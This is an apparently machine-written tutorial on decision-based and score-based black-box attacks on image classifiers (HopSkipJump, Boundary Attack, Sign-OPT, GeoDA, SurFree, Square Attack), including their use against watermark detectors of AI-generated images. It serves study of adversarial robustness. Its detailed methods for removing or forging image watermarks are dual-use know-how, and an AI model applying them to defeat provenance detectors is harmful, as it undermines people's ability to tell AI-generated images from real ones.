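# Black-box query attacks on image classifiers and the size of the perturbation they need

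## Classifiers, queries and the size of a perturbation

An image classifier is a program that takes in an image and returns a label, such as "panda" or "AI-generated". A black-box query attack makes the classifier return a wrong label by changing the image slightly, and the attacker can't see how the program works inside. The attacker submits an image, reads the answer, alters the image and submits it again. Each submission, together with its answer, is a query. The change added to the pixels is the perturbation. Most research in this area studies how much smaller the perturbation becomes when the attacker uses more queries.

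Attacks on trained classifiers are older than the black-box form. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces them through work on spam filters in 2004. The turning point for neural networks came in 2013, when two groups independently used a model's gradients (the rates at which its output changes as each pixel changes) to compute small perturbations that changed its answer. One group coined the term "adversarial example" for the altered image. Both methods needed full access to the model, but later work showed that an attacker who can only query the model can also succeed.

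### Images as points

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Listed in a fixed order, they are the coordinates of a point in a space of d = 150,528 dimensions. Image files usually store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that every coordinate runs from 0 to 1.

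A classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label. Typically it computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. The decision boundary is the surface where the top two scores tie and the returned label changes. An adversarial example is a point close to the original image but on the other side of that surface. The distance from the original to the nearest point of the boundary is the size of the minimal perturbation. No attack can succeed with a smaller one, however many queries it makes and however much the attacker knows.

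### Measuring a change

The literature measures how close two images are in several ways. The perturbation δ is a list of d numbers. Its ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of those numbers. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.02 changes each pixel value by at most 0.02 × 255, or about 5 of the 255 levels.

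The two norms can rank the same pair of changes in opposite orders, so a perturbation size means little without the norm and the dimensions of the image. Shifting all 150,528 values by 0.02 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.02 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.02 × √150,528, or about 7.8. Changing only one value, from 0 to 1, gives a norm of 1 by both measures. The second change is therefore fifty times larger than the first by ℓ∞, but almost eight times smaller by ℓ2.

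The norm of a perturbation does not reliably indicate how visible the change is. Rotating a photograph by about a degree is nearly imperceptible but alters pixel values all over the image, and *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives slight rotations and shifts as examples of changes with a large norm and little visible effect. Blurring an image causes an obvious loss of sharpness but only a small ℓ2 change.

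Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether pixel norms match human perception. Participants looked at a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation step by step until they noticed it. Of 68 recruits, 42 passed the attention checks. In two of the trials, the researchers changed the red value of 288 pixels in the cat picture. The median participant noticed the change at 62 levels when the pixels were scattered at random, but at 37 levels when they were around the cat's eyes. At any given strength, the two perturbations change the same number of values by the same amount, so every norm in the family (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), which includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞, assigns them the same size. No choice of p can therefore account for the gap. The study covered only three photographs, and its participants could always go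 back to the original, which a real viewer seldom has, but one clear counterexample is enough to refute the idea that some pixel norm matches perception.

The usual remedy is a score that imitates human judgement. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced the most common one, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). LPIPS passes two images through a neural network trained on another visual task and records the network's internal activations at several layers. At each position in a layer, it scales the two lists of activations to unit length, subtracts one from the other, multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the squares. It then averages over the positions in each layer and sums over the layers. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean the images are less similar. Zhang and colleagues set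 the weights using a collection of 484,000 human judgements on small image patches. For most of these, people chose which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original.

Across six test sets, people agreed with one another on that question 73.9% of the time; random guessing would score 50%. Plain ℓ2 distance matched people's answers 63.2% of the time. Distances computed from three standard networks, before any adjustment of the weights, matched them 67% to 69% of the time, which is better than ℓ2 but still leaves many disagreements.

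LPIPS is itself a neural network, so it can be attacked too. *E-LPIPS* (2019) constructed pairs of images that look different to people but that LPIPS scores as close, and pairs that look similar but that it scores as far apart. *R-LPIPS* (2023) perturbed images by at most 0.05 in ℓ∞, an almost invisible change, and raised the LPIPS score above 0.5 on nearly every image of a standard test set. Both papers searched for these failures deliberately, and there is no particular reason to expect an attack on another classifier to produce them. LPIPS therefore remains useful for comparing attacks, but a single high or low score is weak evidence of what a person would see. In *SynthID-Image* (2025), which describes the watermark Google puts on its AI-generated images, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues argue that no automatic score can replace human raters, and they used such scores mainly to compare versions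 of their own system.

### What the attacker sees

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its gradients. Few real attackers know this much, but NIST explains that white-box attacks are studied to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. Black-box attackers know little or nothing about the model and can at most submit queries. NIST also has a "gray-box" category for the many cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the network's architecture but not its parameters.

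Query attacks are divided mainly by what the classifier returns. A score-based attack uses the classifier's confidence as well as its label, so the attacker learns from every query whether the last alteration helped, even if the label stays the same. A decision-based attack, also called hard-label, uses only the final label. Thousands of different alterations may produce the same label, and the attacker learns something new only at the decision boundary, where the label changes. Most of this report's evidence comes from the decision-based setting, which remains a standard one. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), for example, assumes an attacker who receives only the top label from an online service.

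An attacker who cannot query the target can still try a transfer attack, which means training or borrowing a substitute model and running a white-box attack on it. The resulting image sometimes fools the target too. Because transfer attacks make no queries to the target, this report discusses them mainly as a supplement to query attacks and as evidence that blocking queries does not prevent every attack.

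### The decision-based problem and the query curve

Let x be the original image and C(x) the label the classifier gives it. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, state the attacker's problem as

minimise d(x′, x) over all images x′, subject to C(x′) ≠ C(x),

where d is a distance such as the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm of x′ − x. This is the untargeted version, in which any wrong label will do. In the targeted version the attacker chooses a label t in advance and the condition becomes C(x′) = t. For a detector with two possible answers the versions coincide.

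The attacker has both x and x′, so it can compute the distance between them without querying the classifier. Checking the condition takes one query for each candidate image, and each answer is only yes or no. A decision-based attack therefore tends to start from an image that already gets the wrong label, however different it looks from the original, and to move towards the original while keeping that label. The attack uses its queries to make the perturbation smaller.

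Score-based attacks usually work in the other direction. In *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), the attacker fixes a maximum perturbation ε, starts from a correctly classified image, and searches within that distance for a misclassified one. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) adds a query budget, the largest number of queries the attacker may make for one image. The attack fails if it reaches that limit without finding a misclassified image. Some decision-based work now reports results in this form too. For example, *GuidedRay* (2026) sets both a query budget and a perturbation threshold.

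Published results therefore report either a success rate at a fixed perturbation size and query budget, or a query curve, which plots the perturbation size an attack has reached against the queries it has spent. The curve is more informative, since a success rate at one threshold does not show when an attack ended just outside it. If the attacker always keeps the best image found so far, and the curve plots the distance used to rank the images, it can only fall or stay level. It can never fall below the minimal perturbation. If it flattens out high up, the boundary may be that far away, or the search may have stalled without finding a nearer crossing. The curve alone does not show which is the case, but if a white-box attack on the same image finds a much smaller perturbation, the search had stalled.

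The large query budgets used in experiments are sometimes practical. When Chen and colleagues wrote, Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests a minute, so 10,000 queries would take under six minutes. A rate limit like this restricts an attacker much less than a cap on the total number of queries would.

### Detectors of AI-generated images

A detector of AI-generated images is a classifier with two labels, so everything above applies to it. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-generated Image Detection*, sort detectors into two kinds. A passive detector looks for traces that the image generator left unintentionally, for instance in the image's frequency pattern. It is trained on real and generated images, like any other classifier. A watermark detector looks for a signal that the generator's owner added deliberately. In the common design, the generator or a second program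 that processes the finished image hides a string of bits in the pixels. The detector decodes a string from any image it receives and compares it with the known one. The share of bits that match is the bit accuracy.

The decoder produces a string from every image, watermarked or not, and some of the bits will match the watermark by chance. The detector therefore flags an image only if its bit accuracy exceeds a threshold τ, chosen to keep the false positive rate, the share of unmarked images flagged, very low. Jiang, Zhang and Gong (2023) calculate this rate in *Evading Watermark based Detection of AI-Generated Content*. Suppose the owner picks the n-bit watermark uniformly at random. Each bit decoded from an unrelated image then matches the watermark independently with probability one half. The chance of exactly k matches is C(n, k)/2ⁿ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions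 out of n, and the false positive rate is the sum of these terms over every k greater than nτ.

Guo and colleagues used a 32-bit watermark called StegaStamp and wanted that chance below 0.0001. Their threshold was 0.8125, which is 26/32, so the detector flags an image only if at least 27 bits match. The number of 32-bit strings that do so is

201,376 + 35,960 + 4,960 + 496 + 32 + 1 = 242,825,

for 27, 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32 matches in turn. Divided by the 2³² possible strings, this comes to about 0.00006. Accepting 26 matches as well would add another 906,192 strings and raise the chance to about 0.00027, which is too high. Longer watermarks can tolerate more errors at the same level of risk: for 256 bits, Jiang and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.613.

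The coin-flip assumption holds on average over all the watermarks the owner might have picked, but it may not hold for the one the owner picks and keeps using. If the decoder tends to output certain strings on unmarked images, and the chosen watermark resembles them, false alarms will be more common than the formula predicts. Gowal and colleagues warn that low false positive rates derived from assumed distributions can mislead, and they measure theirs on large collections of images instead. Even a low rate can produce many false alarms on a large platform. Guo and colleagues cite a figure of about 3,000 images a second for the social network X. If none of those carried the watermark, a false positive rate of 0.00006 would still produce about 15,000 false flags a day.

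An attacker may try to make a detector miss an AI-generated image (removal) or flag an image that is not AI-generated (forgery). Under the 32-bit rule, removal starts from an image with all or nearly all of its bits correct and needs to make at most six of them wrong, whereas forgery starts from around 16 matches and needs 27. A decision-based attacker attempting forgery gets the same negative answer at 17 matches as at 26. The size of the perturbation needed to change those bits depends on the decoder and varies greatly between watermarks.

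*Reject and Report* (2026) divides forgery into "imprinting", in which the attacker adds a false watermark to a particular clean image without visibly changing it, and "reprompting", in which the attacker produces new content that carries the watermark. The size of the perturbation measures the attacker's success only in imprinting, because reprompting has no original image to stay close to.

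## How the attacks search

A label shows which side of the decision boundary an image is on, but not how far away the boundary is or which way it runs. A decision-based attack has to work out both from many labels. HopSkipJump, the attack by Chen and colleagues, repeatedly finds a point on the boundary, estimates the boundary's direction there, and moves to a better point. This section follows HopSkipJump in detail because most other decision-based attacks change one part of this cycle.

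### One iteration of HopSkipJump

The attack starts from a misclassified image, which can be far from the original. In the untargeted version, Chen and colleagues blend the original image x with random noise and raise the share of noise until the label changes. The straight line from this noisy image back to x must cross the decision boundary, and a binary search finds the crossing. The attack submits the midpoint of the line, keeps whichever half has a misclassified image at one end and a correctly classified one at the other, and repeats. For ℓ2 perturbations it stops when the remaining segment is d^(−3/2) of the whole line. With d = 150,528 that is about one part in 58 million, which takes 26 queries. The attack keeps the misclassified end, so it always has a successful adversarial example.

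Close to a boundary point xₜ, a smooth boundary looks like a flat surface. The attack now estimates the surface's normal, the direction perpendicular to it that leads into the misclassified region. Let φ(z) be +1 if the classifier gets image z wrong and −1 if it gets it right. The attack draws B random vectors u₁, …, u_B of length 1, shrinks each to a small length δ, adds it to xₜ and submits the result. The simplest estimate of the normal is

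(1/B) Σ φ(xₜ + δu_b) u_b.

The attack sums the directions of its probes, reversing the direction of any probe that lands outside the misclassified region. Every direction then points at least slightly into that region. The components along the boundary vary in direction and largely cancel, while the components along the normal reinforce one another.

The binary search stops slightly inside the misclassified region, so the probes rarely split evenly, and an uneven split makes the sum noisier. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the average answer φ̄:

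v = [1/(B − 1)] Σ (φ(xₜ + δu_b) − φ̄) u_b, scaled to length 1.

If the classifier gets 70 of 100 probes wrong, φ̄ is 0.4. Those 70 probes then get a weight of 0.6 and the other 30 get a weight of −1.4, so the weights sum to zero.

The probe size δ is a compromise. Large probes reach parts of the boundary that have already curved away, and very small ones all fall on the same side as xₜ and so give no information. Chen and colleagues set δ to the distance between the original and the image from before the last binary search, divided by d. For a distance of 10 in 150,528 dimensions, δ ≈ 0.00007, which changes a typical pixel value by less than a millionth. A researcher can feed these fractional values directly into a network, but saving the image as an ordinary file would round the changes away. The published settings therefore depend on a classifier that accepts fractional pixel values.

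With the normal estimated, the attack takes a step:

x̃ₜ = xₜ + ξₜ v, where ξₜ = ‖xₜ − x‖ / √t.

If the new image x̃ₜ gets the correct label, the attack halves ξₜ until the label is wrong again. A binary search between x̃ₜ and x then finds the next boundary point, xₜ₊₁. Chen and colleagues also tried steps that shrink as 1/t, steps that keep a constant proportion to the distance, and steps of fixed length, but the √t rule worked best. A grid search over step lengths eventually converged about as fast, but it needed extra queries at the start.

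The ℓ∞ version replaces each entry of v with its sign, so every pixel value moves by the same amount. Its binary search gradually tightens a limit on the change to each pixel value, instead of moving the whole image along a straight line.

The number of probes in iteration t is Bₜ = 100√t, which gives 100 in the first iteration, 200 in the fourth and 500 in the twenty-fifth. More probes make the estimate less noisy, but a rough estimate is enough early on, when there is still a lot of distance to remove. Over T iterations the probes add up to roughly 67 × T^(3/2). In *GeoDA*, which presents a rival attack, Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) counted 42 HopSkipJump iterations in 20,000 queries. By the formula, about 18,500 of those queries were probes used to estimate directions.

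### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, and let (a, b) be the change to each, so that the original is at (0, 0). The numbers are too large for real pixels but make the arithmetic easy. The classifier misclassifies every point where 3a + 4b ≥ 12, but the attacker doesn't know this rule or the boundary it defines. The boundary is a straight line with normal (0.6, 0.8), and its nearest point to the original is (1.44, 1.92), at a distance of 2.4.

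The attack starts from the misclassified point (10, 0). The binary search tries a = 5 (wrong label), 2.5 (right), 3.75 (right) and 4.375 (wrong), and closes in on (4, 0). The distance is now 4. Four random probes around (4, 0) might then give these results:

| Direction u | Label | φ | φu |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | wrong | +1 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | wrong | +1 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| (−0.96, 0.28) | right | −1 | (0.96, −0.28) |
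| (−0.28, −0.96) | right | −1 | (0.28, 0.96) |

The last column adds up to (1.44, 2.08), and scaling this to length 1 gives v = (0.57, 0.82). The labels split evenly, so φ̄ is zero and subtracting it changes nothing. The estimate is only about two degrees off the true normal, but it would be much further off with 150,528 dimensions and a few hundred probes.

The first step has length 4/√1 = 4 and leads to (6.28, 3.29), which is 7.1 from the original, so the step makes the perturbation larger. The binary search that follows makes it smaller than it was before the step. The line from the original to the new point is closer in direction to the normal than the old line was, and it meets the boundary at (2.35, 1.23), 2.66 from the original. The second step has length 2.66/√2 = 1.88. If the new probes give v = (0.64, 0.77), the step leads to (3.56, 2.67) and the binary search to (2.00, 1.50), 2.50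 from the original.

The distance has fallen from 10 to 4, then 2.66, then 2.50, and it cannot go below 2.4. The attack stops making progress once the line from the original image meets the boundary at a right angle. On a flat boundary this happens only at the nearest point, but a curved boundary can have several such points, and the attack may stop at one that is not the nearest.

### Random walks and searches over directions

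The parts of this method are older than the research on adversarial examples. *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) traces them to work on digital watermarks from 1997 onwards, in which an attacker who could not see inside a watermark detector queried it repeatedly to remove the mark. Those attacks already used binary search to reach the boundary, estimated the gradient at a boundary point and restricted the search to fewer dimensions. *SurFree* describes HopSkipJump as very similar to the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack, a watermark attack from 2006.

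Research on neural networks started again with a simpler method. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, a random walk through misclassified images that gradually approaches the original. In each round, the attack first moves in a random direction that keeps its distance from the original constant. If the label is still wrong, it moves a little towards the original and checks again. It keeps only the moves that preserve the wrong label.

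The attack by Brendel and colleagues adjusts both step lengths as it runs. If the sideways steps are short enough for the boundary to look flat, about half of them should keep the wrong label. The attack therefore shortens the sideways steps when far fewer than half succeed and lengthens them otherwise. It adjusts the inward steps in the same way, using their own success rate, and stops when they have shrunk almost to zero.

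A rejected move in this walk uses a query without changing the image, which Chen and colleagues describe as a source of waste. A probe that lands on the wrong side of the boundary still provides information about the boundary's direction, and HopSkipJump uses that information by reversing the probe's sign.

*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) introduced OPT, an attack that searches over directions instead of images. For a direction θ, let g(θ) be the distance from the original image to the nearest misclassified image in that direction. The attacker looks for the θ with the smallest g(θ). This helps because labels change in jumps, with no slope to follow, while g usually changes smoothly with direction, even for classifiers that have no gradients, such as decision trees.

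OPT estimates the slope of g by turning the direction slightly and measuring g again:

[(g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β] u,

where u is a random vector and β is 0.005. It averages 20 such estimates and moves θ the opposite way. Every measurement of g needs a binary search of its own, however, so one estimate of the slope takes hundreds of queries.

*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) avoids most of those queries by testing only whether g rises or falls. In the two-dimensional example, the direction (1, 0) meets the boundary at distance 4. If the direction turns ten degrees upwards, the boundary is 3.29 away. OPT would find that distance by binary search. Sign-OPT submits only the point at distance 4 in the turned direction. The classifier returns a wrong label, which shows that the boundary is nearer there. Sign-OPT adds up 200 random vectors, each multiplied by the sign found from its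 one query, to get the direction in which g rises, and moves θ the other way. It measures g again by binary search only after this move.

This sum closely resembles HopSkipJump's estimate, except that Sign-OPT compares directions at a fixed distance from the original, while HopSkipJump places its probes all around the boundary point. Cheng, Singh and colleagues also tried a more careful method, finding a direction that agrees with all 200 signs at once, but it performed almost the same as the plain sum.

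### Using the flatness of the boundary

HopSkipJump takes a limited step along the estimated normal and then searches back towards the original. If the boundary is flat, the normal at any boundary point is also the direction from the original to the nearest boundary point, so the attacker can instead search straight out from the original along the estimated normal. In the two-dimensional example, searching along the first estimate, (0.57, 0.82), would reach the boundary at a distance of 2.402, within a tenth of a per cent of the minimum. HopSkipJump was still at 2.50 after two estimates.

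Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, built the attack qFool on this shortcut, relying on earlier findings that the boundaries of image networks curve little near adversarial examples. Because the boundaries still curve somewhat, qFool repeats the procedure from each new boundary point. With 10,000 queries per image, none of the 250 test images took more than four iterations. Within each iteration, qFool keeps adding probes while they still shrink the perturbation fast enough, then moves on to the next. It used most of its queries in the last iteration, where the boundary point is closest to the original image and an accurate normal helps most.

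GeoDA, by Rahmati and colleagues, does the same and derives the division of queries mathematically. Each iteration should use λ^(−2/3) times as many queries as the one before, where λ is the factor by which an iteration would multiply the remaining excess distance if the estimates were perfect. They set λ to 0.6, so the number of queries starts at 70 and grows by about 41% per iteration. Fourteen iterations use about 20,000 queries, nearly 6,000 of them in the last. After the same total, HopSkipJump is in its forty-second iteration, which uses about 650 probes. Probes within an iteration do not depend on one another's results, so a few large batches also run faster than many small ones on parallel hardware.

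GeoDA also adapts the shortcut to norms other than ℓ2. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single value, so the smallest perturbation that reaches a flat boundary changes every value by the same amount, each in the direction given by the sign of the normal's entry. In the example, the attack moves along (1, 1) and meets the boundary at (1.71, 1.71), which has an ℓ∞ norm of 1.71. The nearest point by ℓ2, (1.44, 1.92), has an ℓ∞ norm of 1.92. To change only a few pixels, GeoDA picks the entries where the estimated normal is largest and moves those to the limit of the valid range.

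All these attacks make no progress while they estimate a direction. HopSkipJump, qFool and GeoDA may use hundreds or thousands of queries on probes before the best image improves, so a plot of distance against queries looks like a staircase. Maho and colleagues note that plotting distance against iterations instead, as earlier papers did, hides these plateaus. Their attack, SurFree, uses no queries to estimate the normal and tries many directions instead.

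SurFree starts from a boundary point at distance D from the original, in a direction u, and draws a random direction w perpendicular to u. It then looks only at the plane that contains both. If the boundary is flat, it cuts this plane in a straight line through the boundary point. The slope of that line is unknown. But the shortest path from the original to a line always meets it at a right angle, so by a theorem of school geometry the nearest point lies on a circle whose diameter runs from the original to the boundary point. SurFree searches only this circle. At an angle θ from u, its points are

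D cos θ (cos θ · u + sin θ · w),

at a distance of D cos θ from the original. A larger angle means a smaller perturbation, but beyond some angle the label turns correct again. With the settings in the paper, SurFree first tries 30° on either side of u, then 20°, then 10°, and stops at the first wrong label. A binary search then pushes the angle up by as much as another 10°. If all six points get the correct label, the attack drops this direction, reduces its largest angle by 2% and draws another.

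From the point (4, 0) in the example, the test at 30° gives (3, 1.73), which is misclassified. The binary search then moves the angle towards 40°, where the distance is 4 × cos 40° = 3.06. In two dimensions there is only one perpendicular direction to try, up or down, and searching along it leads to the nearest point. A real image has 150,527 perpendicular directions, and one picked at random gives only a tiny part of the possible reduction in distance. SurFree therefore makes many small improvements, each using a handful of queries. This suits attacks limited to several hundred queries, for which Maho and colleagues designed it. When many thousands of queries are available, a good estimate of the normal can be worth the queries it takes.

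### Comparing directions without measuring them

*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) saves queries at a different step. It measures perturbations in ℓ∞ and, like OPT, looks for the direction with the nearest boundary. It considers only directions in which every pixel value goes up or down by the same amount r, so a direction is a list of plus and minus signs. The search starts with all plus signs and r = 1, which turns any picture white once the values are clipped to the valid range. It then divides the list into blocks and creates two candidates, one by reversing the signs in one block and the other by reversing the signs in the next. It keeps the better candidate if it is better than the current direction. After going through all the blocks, it halves their size.

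An earlier attack, RayS, uses the same block scheme but finds each candidate's boundary by binary search. ADBA skips this search because it can choose between two directions using any value of r at which only one fools the classifier. Suppose the current direction works at r = 0.40, and the two candidates have boundaries at 0.33 and 0.22. Both candidates fool the classifier at 0.40 and neither does at 0.20, but at 0.30 only the second does, so ADBA chooses it after six queries. Measuring both boundaries to within 0.001 would have taken about 18. The attack continues with r = 0.30 without finding the boundary at 0.22, but later comparisons can reduce r further.

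A refined version, ADBA-md, tests at the median of the expected distribution of boundary distances instead of the midpoint. Each candidate's boundary then has an even chance of lying below the tested value, so the test separates the two candidates half the time. Separating them takes two rounds of two queries on average, matching the four queries per comparison that Wang and colleagues report. However, their search ends once r falls below a preset threshold, so the final perturbation is often larger than the attack could have reached.

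### The starting image

The examples so far started from noise, but the attacks use it differently. Brendel and colleagues draw every pixel at random and discard any image that the classifier labels correctly. HopSkipJump mixes in only as much noise as it needs to change the label. qFool also adds noise to the original, then shrinks the noise by binary search until the image is on the decision boundary. Sign-OPT tries 100 random directions, measures the distance to the boundary in each, and starts from the direction with the shortest distance. This takes more queries at the start but gives the search a better first direction.

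Noise almost never produces a chosen label, so a targeted attack starts from a real image of the target class. That image is usually much further from the original, and the decision boundary between them can curve a lot. Liu and colleagues concluded that their shortcut no longer works there, because a normal estimated far from the original does not point from the original to the nearest boundary. The targeted version of qFool therefore takes a short step along the normal and searches back along the line to the original, much as HopSkipJump does.

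The starting image can also determine where the search ends. Chen and colleagues suspect that starting from an arbitrary image of the target class can trap HopSkipJump in a poor local minimum, where every small move makes the perturbation larger although a much smaller one exists elsewhere. Maho and colleagues saw a similar problem with QEBA, another attack that estimates gradients. Its final images often kept the label of the random starting image and were sometimes far from the best solution. By contrast, Brendel and colleagues found the Boundary Attack's results very stable across starting points.

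A closer starting image does not guarantee a smaller perturbation. Liu and colleagues used qFool to make a classifier label a photograph of a school bus "golden retriever", starting from three different pictures of dogs and using about 100,000 queries for each. By their distance measure, the pictures started 0.122, 0.192 and 0.211 from the bus, and the final perturbations measured 0.00031, 0.00071 and 0.00031, respectively. In this one example, the same attack on the same image and target produced perturbations that differed by more than a factor of two, and the nearest and furthest starting pictures led to equally small ones. Maho and colleagues gave every attack they compared the same first adversarial image, so that none would benefit from a lucky start.

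### Searching only some patterns

A random probe in 150,528 dimensions is nearly parallel to the boundary, so its label provides little information about the normal. Many attacks therefore draw their probes from a smaller set of patterns. They usually use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes in brightness across the picture to fine texture between neighbouring pixels. The attacks keep only the slow, low-frequency patterns, which carry most of the visible content. qFool uses 75 × 75 = 5,625 of them, a number Liu and colleagues chose by testing different values on 250 training images.

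However, the nearest boundary point may lie outside the allowed set. In the two-dimensional example, an attacker who could change only the first pixel value could not bring the distance below 4 with any number of queries. The limit would be 3 if they could change only the second value, and it is 2.4 if they can change both. Restricting the search lowers the early part of the query curve if the allowed patterns suit the classifier, but it can raise the level where the curve flattens out.

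For ordinary image classifiers the trade is often a good one. Rahmati and colleagues found that low-frequency probes reduced GeoDA's ℓ2 perturbation by about 27%. Maho and colleagues compared several choices for SurFree on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, and measured the mean ℓ2 distance after 100 and 1,000 queries:

| Patterns the attack may use | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
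| All pixels | 27.23 | 17.20 |
| Half of the DCT patterns, whole image | 26.50 | 15.35 |
| A quarter of the DCT patterns, whole image | 32.08 | 21.23 |
| Half of the DCT patterns, in 8 × 8 blocks | 19.49 | 10.69 |
| A quarter of the DCT patterns, in 8 × 8 blocks | 18.26 | 9.93 |

The kind of pattern mattered more than the number. Keeping only a quarter of the whole-image patterns made the attack worse than no restriction, but the same cut helped slightly when the DCT was applied to blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, as in JPEG files. Each block pattern is confined to one part of the picture, while a whole-image pattern spreads across all of it. SurFree's final version uses half of the block patterns and makes each one stronger where the original image already contains a lot of that pattern, because existing texture hides added texture.

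Choosing which directions to probe involves assumptions about what the classifier responds to. Low-frequency probes could do worse than unrestricted ones against a detector that relies on fine, high-frequency traces. An attacker who has a similar model can use it to make a better guess about which directions matter. GeoDA can compute the boundary's normal on a substitute network and stretch its random probes in that direction, which combines a transfer attack with a query attack. Some of the probes still cover the other directions in case the guess is poor.

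### Square Attack and why it needs a different plot

Score-based attacks have more to go on. HopSkipJump's φ is really the sign of a hidden quantity, the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the original label. A classifier that returns its scores reveals the quantity itself. Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, introduced, uses the same difference with the sign turned round. *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) gives the quantity that the attack minimises as

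L = f_y(x′) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x′),

where f_k(x′) is the score of label k for the altered image x′, and y is the original label. The image is misclassified as soon as L drops below zero.

The attacker first fixes the largest allowed perturbation, ε. In each round, the attack changes the pixel values in a randomly placed square, submits the image and keeps the change if L falls. According to *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022), the squares shrink on a fixed schedule, and every step uses the full permitted perturbation. The attack does not estimate a gradient, so defences that work by hiding or distorting gradients do not affect it.

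Suppose a classifier gives "panda" a score of 0.80 and the next-highest class 0.10, so L is 0.70. A new square changes the scores to 0.78 and 0.11. L falls to 0.67, so the attack keeps the square. A decision-based attacker sees only the top label, which is "panda" both times, and so could not detect the change.

The query curve is informative for HopSkipJump, but for Square Attack it would be nearly flat, because the perturbation has size ε almost from the beginning. The informative plot for Square Attack is the share of images misclassified within a given number of queries, at a stated ε. With no limit on perturbation size, HopSkipJump's success rate would always be 100%, because the attack always has a misclassified image.

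The distances found by a decision-based attack are easy to convert into success rates at a fixed perturbation size, but the reverse conversion is harder. Maho and colleagues define the success rate of a decision-based attack as the share of images whose distance is at most some target after K queries. One set of query curves gives this rate for every target and every K. The attack in the two-dimensional example succeeds after one iteration if the target is 3, after two if it is 2.6, and never if it is 2.3. A run of Square Attack tests only a single ε, so a researcher who wants to know how small a perturbation would have been enough has to run it again for each further value.

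Even at a shared threshold ε, the comparison favours attacks that use the threshold in their search. Square Attack uses every query to try to cross the decision boundary with a perturbation of exactly that size, and ADBA stops searching once its perturbation is smaller than ε. HopSkipJump doesn't use the threshold and keeps shrinking the perturbation, so its success rate at one value of ε doesn't reflect any further reduction below ε.

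## What theory says about queries and perturbation size

### Random noise and the nearest boundary point

Random noise has to be strong to change a classifier's answer, even on an image that a tiny perturbation in the right direction would push over the decision boundary. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) calculated the difference in *Robustness of classifiers*. Suppose the minimal perturbation has size r and the boundary is flat, with unit normal n. A step of length s in a unit direction v moves the image s(v·n) closer to the boundary, where v·n is the cosine of the angle between v and n, so the image reaches the boundary when s = r/(v·n).

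The squares of the d components of v add up to 1, so on average each square is 1/d. A random v is equally likely to point in any direction, so its component along n, v·n, is typically about 1/√d in size. Reaching the boundary therefore takes a step of order r√d along v, or along −v if v points away from the boundary. For an image with d = 150,528, √d is 388, so random noise has to be hundreds of times larger than the minimal perturbation. Most of the query curve lies between these two sizes.

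Fawzi and colleagues also covered the cases in between. The best perturbation an attacker can find within a random set of m dimensions has size about r√(d/m), which is r when m = d and r√d when m = 1. An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum.

The formula fits real networks well. Fawzi and colleagues tested it on four pairs of network and image dataset, using 1,000 images per pair and full access to each network. When m was one hundredth of d, the perturbations were on average 4% to 10% larger than predicted. Results for individual images varied more, especially on the small handwritten-digit network, where the standard deviation was about a third of the predicted value.

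Fawzi and colleagues' proof for curved boundaries requires very low curvature. They define curvature as κ = 1/R, where R is the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side without crossing it. The proof requires R to be at least 5r × d/m, which is 5,000r for m = d/1000 but about 750,000r for a single random direction in a colour photograph. They could not measure κ itself in so many dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries, and the curvature in some of these slices met the condition for m = d/1000. The r√d rule for a single direction therefore rests more on the flat case and on how well the formula fits in experiments than on a proof for real networks.

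### What labels buy

A decision-based attacker has to estimate the best direction from many yes-or-no answers, and a simplified model shows how quickly the estimate improves with more queries. Suppose the attacker has found a point on a flat boundary and sends N probes around it. Each probe adds a vector g of d independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and variance 1, scaled down so that the probe stays close to the boundary point. As in HopSkipJump and GeoDA, the attacker reverses g if the label is correct, then averages the vectors from all the probes.

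The average has a useful part and a noisy part:

- Along the normal, every probe now has a positive component, the absolute value of a Gaussian number. Its mean is √(2/π), about 0.80.
- In each of the other d − 1 directions, the label carries no information, so the components have mean 0. Averaging N of them leaves a random error with variance 1/N. Over all these directions, the squared errors add up to about (d − 1)/N.

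The tangent of the angle between the average and the true normal is the noisy part divided by the useful part, so its square is π(d − 1)/(2N). A search from the original image at that angle to the normal meets the boundary at r divided by the cosine of the angle. Since 1/cos² = 1 + tan², the crossing distance is about

r√(1 + π(d − 1)/(2N)).

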